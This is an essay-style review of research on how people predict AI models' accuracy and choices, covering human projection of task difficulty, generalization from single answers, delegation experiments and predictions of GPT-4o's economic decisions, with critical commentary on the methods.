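Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, asked 911 people for the probability that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had correctly answered particular school mathematics questions. The average answer was 80%, and ChatGPT scored 82%. But people expected it to do much better on questions humans find easy than on those they find hard, and it did about equally well on both. Their predictions were almost no help in identifying the questions it got wrong.

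### How people judge ability

If a student gets 6 × 7 wrong, her teacher won't expect her to manage calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux model this kind of inference. In their model, a person predicting a student's results assumes that she has a single ability, θ, that each question has a difficulty, δ, and that her chance of success rises with θ and falls with δ. The person can't see θ directly, so they infer it from her successes and failures and use it to predict how she will do on other questions.

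The model also assumes that failures separate strong students from weak ones better on easy questions, and that successes do so better on hard questions. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 20%. Before seeing any of her work, we should give her a 40% chance of solving a hard question. Seeing one result changes that chance as follows.

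| Her result on one question | Chance that she is strong | Chance that she solves another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Failed an easy one | 5% | 22% |
| Failed a hard one | 33% | 33% |
| Solved an easy one | 55% | 42% |
| Solved a hard one | 75% | 50% |

Failing an easy question is stronger evidence that a student is weak than failing a hard one, because a weak student is 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy question (20% against 1%) but only twice as likely to fail a hard one.

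Test designers reason in much the same way. The organization behind the questions in this experiment estimates students' ability with the formula

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ))),

where c allows for guessing and a measures how sharply the question separates students. With guessing, the argument about successes fails for extremely hard questions, since a right answer to one of those is probably luck. Dreyfuss and Raux intend their assumption for the easier part of the range.

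So far this is about judging people. To apply it to AI, they assume that people partly substitute human difficulty for the AI's own:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

They call this human projection, and λ is its strength, from 0 to 1. One can derive the formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and adjust it as they learn about the AI. The less reliable their information, the closer λ is to 1. Someone with λ = 1 can still think the AI is far better than any human, because λ concerns only which questions are harder than others.

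Two predictions follow. People should be less confident about the AI on questions that humans find harder. And after seeing the AI's result on one question, they should be more confident in it if that question was hard than if it was easy, whether the AI got it right or wrong. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, registered both predictions the day before the experiment was due to start.

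### The experiment

The 414 multiple-choice questions came from TIMSS, an international series of tests for students in fourth grade, eighth grade and the last year of high school. Dreyfuss and Raux left out questions that relied on pictures, which ChatGPT couldn't process at the time. Many of the questions weren't online, so those are unlikely to have been in ChatGPT's training data.

The researchers defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. They collected 18,360 answers from 1,342 adults, or about 44 answers per question. People got 95% of the easiest tenth of the questions right and 21% of the hardest tenth. In August 2023, the researchers gave each question to ChatGPT once. It failed nearly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern that no human test-taker showed.

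In December 2023, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen human. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Fewer than a quarter of the people predicting ChatGPT had ever used such a system, so this group first watched it write a cover letter, explain wormholes and attempt a logic puzzle. Each participant then solved ten mathematics questions and stated the chance that ChatGPT (or the random human) had answered each one correctly. Solving the questions made people read them carefully, but it also made it hard to ignore how difficult they were for a human.

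The researchers used the binarized scoring rule to pay participants for accuracy. Danz and colleagues had found that explaining this rule made reports worse, so the researchers described it in plain words and put the details behind a button. The prize was 10 cents per prediction, so someone who believed the probability was 90% but wrote 100% lost a tenth of a cent on average. Some people who answered 100% may therefore have meant "almost certainly".

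### What people predicted

| | Predicting ChatGPT | Predicting a random human |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief | 80% | 64% |
| Share of beliefs at exactly 100% | 43% | 14% |
| Belief on the easiest questions | about 90% | about 85% |
| Belief on the hardest questions | about 65% | about 30% |
| Change in belief per extra point of difficulty | −0.32 points | −0.67 points |
| Actual change in success per extra point of difficulty | close to zero | −1 point |

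(The last figure for humans is −1 by definition, since difficulty is the share of people who failed.)

People had a fairly good idea of which questions other people find hard, though they underestimated how much difficulty affects accuracy. They expected the same questions to be harder for ChatGPT, but with about half the effect. As a result, they overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones, and the two errors nearly canceled out in the average. Few people had blind faith in ChatGPT, since only about 3% answered 100% every time.

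If people were perfectly calibrated, a belief 50 points higher would go with a success rate 50 points higher. The actual difference in success rate was 29 points in the human group and 3 points in the ChatGPT group.

Dreyfuss and Raux also report that beliefs explained 39% of the variation in human performance and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison is a little unfair to the people predicting ChatGPT, because human performance was measured by the share of people who solved each question, which averages out most of the luck, while ChatGPT's was measured by a single right or wrong answer. The comparison of 29 points with 3 doesn't have this problem.

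Someone who knew only ChatGPT's overall accuracy and said 82% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The participants did worse. Since 43% of their beliefs were 100% and the average was 80%, the other beliefs must have averaged about 65%. ChatGPT was wrong roughly 18% of the time whatever people said, so a belief of 100% scored about 0.18 on average. A belief of 65% scored about 0.148 + (0.82 − 0.65)², which is also about 0.18. The participants' average score would therefore have been about 0.18 if all the other beliefs had been exactly 65%, and the variation among those beliefs made it worse. In Murphy's decomposition, the participants had almost no resolution, like someone who always says 82%, but they also had a reliability penalty that such a person avoids.

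These misjudgments could easily mislead a supervisor. One who shares the participants' beliefs expects errors in 10% of answers to the easiest questions and 35% of answers to the hardest. If checking is worthwhile above a 15% chance of error, she should check everything, but she skips the easy questions. If the threshold is 25%, she should check nothing, but she checks the hard questions. She makes both mistakes even though her belief about ChatGPT's overall accuracy is nearly right.

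It isn't clear that anyone could have done much better. GPT-3.5 might have had about an 82% chance of success on every question, in which case no forecaster could expect to beat 0.148. Or it might have failed some questions every time, for reasons that an expert could learn to recognize. The experiment asked each question only once, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. It shows that how hard a question is for humans was a poor guide to GPT-3.5's mistakes, but not whether anything else would have predicted them well.

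It is also unclear why the slope for ChatGPT was only half the slope for humans. People may have projected only partly, or they may have projected fully but thought ChatGPT so able that it would do well even on hard questions. To test the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of the human group who were most optimistic about other people, and found that their beliefs closely matched the average beliefs about ChatGPT. This is some support for full projection, but selecting people who gave high numbers would flatten the slope anyway, because nobody can report more than 100%.

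A cleaner comparison would match the human and the AI on overall accuracy. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) did this in an experiment that paid people up to $2 for estimating how well either another participant or an AI agent performed. In the high-accuracy mathematics condition, for example, the human scored 90.0% and the AI 89.6%. Because the two perform almost equally well, any difference in what people expect has to come from their ideas about humans and AI.

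### Learning from one answer

In the second part of the experiment, each person gave a probability that ChatGPT (or the human) would answer one more hard question correctly. They then saw how ChatGPT (or the human) had done on a different question, either easy or hard, and gave a new probability for the first one. Dreyfuss and Raux used only hard questions for the predictions because, according to the registration, people's confidence in ChatGPT on easy questions was already above 90% and had little room to rise.

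The figures below come from multiplying the estimated effect of one point of difficulty by the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard questions people saw.

| | ChatGPT | Random human |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a hard success, compared with an easy success | 13 points | 16 points |
| Extra fall after an easy failure, compared with a hard failure | 5 points | 11 points |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but for ChatGPT the support is weakest for the most memorable part of the theory, that failing an easy question is especially damaging. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also give more weight to questions that resemble the one they are predicting. Failing an easy question suggests low ability, but people may partly discount it because the question is not much like the hard one they have to predict. A correct answer to a hard question suggests high ability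 and comes from a similar question, so people have both reasons to give it weight.

The people judging ChatGPT also saw a screenshot of its output, because some of its failures were hard to believe without one. They may have reacted to how foolish the answer looked as well as to how easy the question was.

GPT-3.5's accuracy was about the same at every difficulty level, so a correct answer to a hard question should have raised people's estimates about as much as a correct answer to an easy one. People who raised their estimates more after a correct answer to a hard question were treating it as a sign of general mathematical ability, as it would be in a human.

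### Mistakes that look less human

Besides difficulty, people might also project the kinds of misunderstanding a person would have. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a library of prepared answers that the site's staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a question the user didn't ask.

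Two parents asked Dewey which car seat was best. Dewey told one where in the car to install the seat and told the other how to choose a brand of baby food. Neither answer was useful, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake. The researchers labeled about 2,200 real conversations by hand and found five pairs like this one, in which parents gave both answers the same median rating for usefulness. Other parents estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question as Dewey had. For the car seats, their median estimates were 13% for the installation advice and 0.5% for the baby food advice.

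The main experiment involved 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, then two useless ones. The useless answers were the more humanlike mistakes for one group and the stranger ones for the other. After each answer, people estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, with a 10-cent bonus for coming within ten points. They also rated their trust in Dewey from 1 to 7.

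Both groups lost confidence after the useless answers, but the fall in estimated accuracy was 80% larger in the group that saw the stranger mistakes, and the fall in trust was 75% larger. After the first useless answer, this group's estimates of Dewey's accuracy were about 14 points lower than the other group's. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the gap can't reflect a real difference in its ability.

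The mistakes also affected what people did. When participants were offered a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles at the end, those who had seen the stranger mistakes were about nine percentage points less likely to choose Dewey. Among people who hadn't known the website before, 3.4% of those who saw the more human mistakes used Dewey in the next three weeks, compared with 0.9% of those who saw the stranger ones. These percentages represent only about 15 people and four people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

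The two answers in each pair had the same median rating for usefulness, but in all five pairs the more human mistake had a slightly higher average rating, by 0.14 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, and the effects on beliefs, trust and choices remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for usefulness. Still, some of these effects may come from the more human mistakes being slightly more useful.

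The chatbot Dewey picks its answers using a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, which only partly matches a human sense of similarity. A bizarre mistake, such as confusing car seats with baby food, may therefore be weak evidence about its other answers, although the same mistake by a human adviser would rightly make us question everything else she said. Parents who rated Dewey's answers found most of them useful. Still, chatbots that make many strange mistakes might also be worse overall, and testing this would require comparing several chatbots.

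### Is projection a mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on this. They point out that most users know very little about how an AI system works, and that human performance is a natural starting point, especially since the systems learn from human writing. People could instead ignore how hard tasks are for humans and learn about each kind of task separately. That avoids the false assumption, but it takes many more observations, and people might give up on a useful system before making them.

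The slope of people's beliefs could be reasonable. Someone who thought ChatGPT's mistakes were equally likely to follow human difficulty or to be unrelated to it should have reported about half the slope she would report for humans, and on average people did almost exactly that. The many answers of 100% are harder to defend, even allowing for the tiny prize, because a person who doesn't know where a system fails has little reason to be certain about any one question.

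How well projection works also depends on the system. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same questions to GPT-4 and to Google's Bard in August 2023. Bard got about 65% right, and its success rate fell by roughly 0.3 points for each extra point of human difficulty, which is about the rate of decline people expected of ChatGPT. GPT-4 got about 95% right, and its success rate fell only slightly on harder questions.

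Projection does more harm when people use it to decide which tasks to hand over. If a firm has easy and hard tasks and an AI system beats its workers only at the hard ones, the firm should use the system only for those. But a firm that projects sees the system beat its workers at hard tasks, concludes that it has more ability than they do, and hands over the easy tasks too. If the system then does badly enough on those, the firm lowers its estimate of the system's ability and may take all the tasks back. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully never settles on using the system for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable. They tested the idea in a 60-round delegation experiment.

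GPT-3.5 is long superseded, and its flat 82% doesn't describe current systems. School mathematics is also no longer a good way to test people's predictions. Even with GPT-4, always saying 95% would have given a Brier score of 0.0475 and always saying 100% would have given 0.05, so overconfidence would barely have affected the scores. A new version of the experiment would need tasks that current models still fail fairly often.

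## How people generalize from one answer to the next

Dreyfuss and Raux studied how one mathematics answer changes what people expect of the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same effect in subjects from law to astronomy. They argue that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still perform worse in practice, because its successes lead people to use it for questions it gets wrong. Their argument that this can happen is sound, but their evidence that it did happen with GPT-4 is much weaker.

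### When the better model does worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. People who use a general-purpose model choose their own questions, and what they choose depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define *human-deployed performance* as the share of correct answers among the questions people choose to give a model:

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f).

Here h(x | f) is how often people give question x to model f, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. On a benchmark, h would be the same for every model.

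People can't test a model on every question before using it, so they extrapolate from a few answers. The *human generalization function*, b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing f's answer to another question, x′.

Suppose two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both and correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic. But she also concludes that B can do mathematics in general, since a person who knew multivariable calculus would know single-variable calculus. The results for ten questions of each type are as follows.

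| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 30 questions | 10 | 20 |
| Questions she gives it | 10 | 30 |
| Correct among those | 100% | 67% |

B has the lower human-deployed performance, although it answers every question that A does and ten more. This measure ignores the questions she keeps for herself. B gives her 20 right answers and ten wrong ones, while A gives her ten right answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, B scores 20 − 10k and A scores 10, so B is the worse choice only when k is greater than 1.

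Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right. If people give the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. The proof doesn't restrict how people choose questions, so how often reversals happen depends on how people actually generalize.

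### The survey

Participants estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey named no models, so the estimates were about a hypothetical system. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two AI benchmarks, MMLU (mostly academic and professional knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles chosen because language models found them difficult).

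In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates at all. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its answer about a television sitcom. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs those would be. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere, in case BERT had missed some. This produced 18,480 responses. For a final test they collected at least eight responses to each of 492 further pairs and recorded the majority view on each as one example, for a total of 18,972 examples.

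Each participant was paid a flat $2.50 to judge 15 pairs, and half finished within 12 minutes. They had no financial reason to think hard and could finish fastest by leaving their estimates unchanged, so the survey may understate how often people generalize. But carelessness can't explain why participants changed their beliefs much more reliably for some pairs than for others.

### Predicting when beliefs change

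If people generalize consistently, a program should be able to predict which answers will change their estimates. Its accuracy is measured by the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of change to a randomly chosen case where the estimate changed than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the first answer was right | 0.599 |
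| Also knowing whether both questions came from the same task | 0.688 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.812 |
| Llama-2 (7B), trained on the survey | 0.755 |
| Llama-2 (13B), trained on the survey | 0.787 |
| GPT-3.5, shown ten examples | 0.537 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.640 |

The wording of the questions clearly helps predict how people generalize, so their generalizations do have a structure. However, the 0.812 is probably higher than BERT would score on ordinary pairs, because the test pairs were chosen using its own predictions. Two-thirds came from the 1% of pairs with the highest predicted chance of changing beliefs, and a third from the 1% with the lowest.

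Vafa and colleagues also suggest that language models lose some of the information needed for this task as they get larger. I don't think the table supports that, because BERT and the Llama models learned from thousands of responses while GPT-4 was given ten, and the larger of the two Llama models did better.

People changed their beliefs about a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time when the first answer was wrong and 32% when it was right. The difficulty of the questions seemed to matter too. People often revise their view of how well a model knows chemistry after it gets a simple question about colors wrong, but not after it gets one right. One participant explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". This fits the idea that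 people judge an AI's ability as they would a student's.

Generalizing from one answer to the next may work better for predicting people than for predicting models. In a small side study, participants saw answers from humans and AI systems and predicted further answers in high school chemistry and logic. The more confident they were, the more often the humans were right, but the relationship was less clear for the AI systems. Participants didn't know which answers came from AI, so attitudes to AI can't explain the difference, but the human answers came from only 15 people.

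### Cheap and costly mistakes

The main result compares eight models, from Alpaca, a small model from 2023, to GPT-4. No people used the models in this part. Vafa and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of questions and checked whether each model answered them correctly. They used BERT to estimate what a person would believe about the second question after seeing the result on the first. If BERT predicted no change, the simulated person kept her original belief. Otherwise, her belief moved toward the survey's average for people who had seen a right answer or a wrong one.

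They then scored each belief b by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. High beliefs score well when the model is right, and low beliefs score well when it is wrong. The number α says how much more the wrong answers matter, and corresponds to using the model only when one's belief exceeds α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. Finally, they divided by the highest possible score for that model, so that every result falls between 0 and 1. Higher is better.

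| Threshold for using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

When mistakes matter little, the larger models generally do better, and GPT-4 is first by a clear margin. It is still first at 90%, but at 99% it comes last of the eight and Alpaca comes first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model may do worse on the questions people choose for it when mistakes matter a lot.

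The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is tiny. Almost all the weight there falls on the questions a model gets wrong, so the score is roughly one minus the average belief that the model would get those questions right. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means simulated people gave it about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The table has no margins of error, and a more accurate model's score depends mostly on fewer of the 500 pairs, because it gets fewer questions wrong.

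A bigger problem is that a weaker model can get a better score even when people don't overestimate the stronger one. Suppose people give a model a 65% chance of answering the next question correctly after seeing any right answer, and a 50% chance after any wrong one. One model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and both make their mistakes at random. The average belief is 62% for the strong model and 56% for the weak one. People underestimate the strong model by 18 points and overestimate the weak one by 16, yet the weak model gets the better score at 99%, about 0.44 against 0.39.

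This happens because dividing by the highest possible score removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. If people in this example used each model in proportion to their belief in it, they would accept about 12 wrong answers out of 100 questions from the strong model and 34 from the weak one. Someone with a 99% threshold and a belief of 62% wouldn't use either model.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the comparison with a logarithmic penalty. GPT-4 again came first at 50% and last at 99%, so the reversal doesn't depend on the linear formula. But at 99%, the logarithmic version also gives nearly all the weight to wrong answers, so it favors models that people doubt more.

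I think right answers raise people's confidence even on questions the model will get wrong. In one case from the survey, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked players swapping positions on a soccer team, and people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then failed. But the simulation doesn't establish that anyone would have been better off with Alpaca than with GPT-4, even when mistakes have serious consequences.

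*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who divides limited time between projects that she completes with an AI's help. A larger AI lowers her total output only if she overestimates it and so spends too little time on each project, and even then only over some range of sizes. If she judges the AI accurately, a larger one always raises total output, because she can safely spend less time on each project and finish more of them. If she underestimates it, output still rises with size, but more slowly.

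### Several answers, and money at stake

Nobody appears to have repeated the model-size comparison on newer models or with real users. Later experiments tested how people generalize when they see more than one answer and can earn money by using the AI well.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. People did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round they chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

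People carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of its performance was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational. That seems too strict, because an unfamiliar system's performance on one task can reasonably count as some evidence about how it will do on another. In this experiment that evidence was misleading, which mattered because people who expected more of the AI handed it more decisions.

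This may be consistent with the 2024 survey, in which most answers did not change people's reported beliefs about unrelated questions. Ten answers are better evidence than one, and a single answer may shift a belief too little for people to change the number they report.

Within each task, people learned slowly, changing their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule required. To work out what the rule required, Biswas and colleagues asked people in advance what they would believe if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If someone puts the chance of a right answer at 50% and says that seeing one would raise it to 60%, her belief has the weight of four earlier observations, two right and two wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the size of every later step. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in people's replies to the hypothetical questions, which would make even a perfect learner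 look slow.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance with bids. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Someone indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents times what she thinks the tool's chance of success is.

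| Success rate they saw | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids. Even so, a 40-point difference in the tool's record made only a 12-point difference in the chance implied by their bids.

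The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. If people judge AI by human standards, failures on the simplest diagrams should have lowered their bids more. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after failures on the most complex ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Making models easier to generalize about

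Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not need an AI to fail the way a human would in order to predict it, as long as they can see where it fails. A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. In their experiment, all the failures were at one end of the range, so people could perhaps learn the pattern whichever end it was.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a test designed for humans is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways humans do. Otherwise, the model can answer the key questions correctly without the understanding that those answers would indicate in a person. The paper found high rates of this in capable models, on subjects including literary techniques and game theory.

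Larger models may fail less often without becoming easier to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with safe spans of 2 meters and dangerous ones of 8. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of her time on the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but she would still spend 80% of her time on the longer ones. If she could see the pylons, she could use only the short spans, so in Gans's model using an AI selectively can be worthwhile even when using it blindly is not.

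One possible source for such a map is the model's internal activity before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that this activity predicts a model's failures less well when the model reasons at length. Models then solve more of the problems that humans find hard, but the activity still tracks how hard humans find a problem.

In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing users how often people prefer a model's answers to another model's on each type of task. Users could then look up a model's record on a type of task instead of generalizing from other tasks. But these win rates measure preference, and a model can win most comparisons on a type of task where both models are usually wrong. Gu found that the task types help predict which model wins, but this doesn't show whether seeing the win rates would make users' expectations more accurate.

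## Predicting the choices an AI makes on a person's behalf

Many decisions that people might hand to an AI system, such as how much to give to charity or how much money to put at risk, have no right answer because they depend on what the person wants. Before delegating such a decision, people need some idea of what the system would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to predict GPT-4o's choices in problems of this kind. On average, people expected GPT-4o to choose much as humans do, and each person's predictions leaned toward their own choices.

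### Nine choices and ten predictions

In January 2025, the participants first made nine choices for real money, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent. They decided how much to invest in two gambles, and how large a payment in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four versions of the dictator game, they decided how much to give to a stranger who had no say. They also played a prisoner's dilemma and a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess.

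Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a human user. They could read its instructions, which described a busy user who might earn tokens but contained no information about the user's tastes. For each problem, and for one new problem, they predicted the chatbot's average choice. They earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average.

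| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy | Self-projection slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest some of 100 tokens (35% chance of tripling them) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Invest some of 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times as many) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Payment in 60 days worth 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
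| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give away some of 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, doubled for the stranger | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, halved for the stranger | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
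| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The researchers summarized each problem with a measure they call *relative prediction accuracy*. Let X be people's average choice, P their average prediction and Y the AI's average choice. Then

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|).

The accuracy measure is 1 if the average prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 if it matches the human choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In the 100-token dictator game, people gave away 27.27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 31.68, but it gave away 48.94. The prediction was 4.41 tokens from the human choice and 17.26 from GPT-4o's, a total of 21.67, so the accuracy was 1 − 17.26/21.67, or 0.20. People expected GPT-4o to be more generous than they were, but they predicted only a fifth of the actual difference. Across the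 nine problems, the measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

The measure ignores whether a prediction moves from a person's own choice toward the AI's choice or away from it. In the first gamble, investing 100 tokens returns 105 on average, so anyone a little cautious should invest very little, and GPT-4o invested about 12. People invested 32 and predicted that GPT-4o would invest 36, which is further from its choice than their own investment was. Their score is still 0.15 because the formula uses absolute differences. Without the absolute values, the formula is (P − X)/(Y − X), where P is the prediction, X is people's own investment and Y is GPT-4o's, and the score is −0.22.

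The value can also be low when individuals expect the AI to behave unlike a human. If half the group had expected it to be much more generous than people and half much less generous, the average prediction would have matched the human average, giving an accuracy of zero. Predictions did vary widely, with a standard deviation of 26 tokens in the 100-token dictator game, the same as for people's own choices.

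### Self-projection

Much of what is known about individual beliefs comes from a second analysis. For each problem, He and colleagues fitted the line

prediction = α + ρ × (own choice − average choice).

The slope ρ measures *self-projection*, people's tendency to expect the AI to choose as they would. In the 100-token dictator game it was 0.35, so someone who gave 10 tokens more than another person predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more. The slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The lowest was for the prisoner's dilemma, where people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did.

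Everyone was predicting the same number, so a generous person and a selfish one couldn't both be right. Still, a person's own choice explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in predictions. Careless choices may have hidden some of the effect, since they are a poor measure of what someone prefers. Correcting for this with each person's answers to related problems raised the slopes for the gambles and dictator games to between 0.41 and 0.55.

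The tenth problem tested whether people had simply repeated their earlier answers. It was a dictator game with 200 tokens, which participants had to predict but had never played. For every 10 additional tokens they had given in the 100-token game, participants predicted that the AI would give about 8.5 more out of 200. Choices in the 100-token game explained 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in the two gambles explained 4% and less than 1%. People therefore seem to have projected their generosity onto the AI. They may still have anchored on an earlier answer, though, since someone who remembered giving 30 tokens out of 100 could easily have doubled it.

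People may also have assumed that a capable assistant makes the sensible choice. They had just chosen what seemed sensible to them, so they would predict that the AI would choose the same thing, even without thinking that it shared their personality.

In September 2025, another 300 people made the nine choices and then predicted the average choice of other participants. They also projected their own choices onto others, with slopes from 0.22 to 0.59. On average, the slope for AI was 0.87 times the slope for humans, so people don't project only onto AI. But their average predictions about humans were much more accurate. In the 100-token dictator game, people gave 20.1 tokens on average and predicted 23.9, an error of about 4 tokens, compared with 17 for predictions about GPT-4o. The two samples differed somewhat in age and generosity, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

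People have more reason to project their own choices onto other people than onto an AI system. When a participant predicts the average choice of a group she belongs to, her own choice is a small piece of evidence about that average. Her choice is evidence about an AI system only to the extent that the system chooses as people do, and GPT-4o often didn't.

Experience with AI did not seem to help. People who used AI at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough that experience could have removed over a third of the effect. The results for accuracy are clearer. With every problem rescaled to 0–100, people's predictions missed GPT-4o's choice by roughly a third of the range, and frequent users' errors were only 0.1 points smaller. This isn't very surprising, since someone who uses a chatbot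 for tasks like drafting emails rarely sees how it would divide money with a stranger.

### Unnamed models, narrow windows and outside help

The participants didn't know which model they were predicting, and their measured accuracy depends heavily on which model the experimenters chose. In the 100-token dictator game, GPT-4o gave away 49 tokens, GPT-4o-mini 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. Participants predicted 32 on average. If the experimenters had picked GPT-4o-mini, relative prediction accuracy in this game would have been very high, at 0.94.

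The measure exceeded 0.5 in five of the 36 combinations of nine problems and four models, all involving the two smaller models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro it never rose above about 0.2. People therefore misjudged both larger models, but they weren't wrong about "AI" in general, because the four systems had little in common. Self-projection is less affected by the choice of model, because people's predictions would have followed their own choices to the same degree whichever model the researchers had chosen.

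The payment rule also favored high guesses from people who had no idea of the answer, because the range of winning guesses widened as GPT-4o's average rose. In the first gamble, its average of 11.8 gave a range of 10.6 to 12.9, so the only winning whole numbers were 11 and 12. In the second gamble, anything from 111 to 135 won. If a person thinks every average from 0 to 100 is equally likely, guessing 50 gives her a 10% chance of the prize and guessing 90 gives her 18%. The low predictions in the dictator games suggest that few people worked this out, and the 10-cent prize gave them little reason to try.

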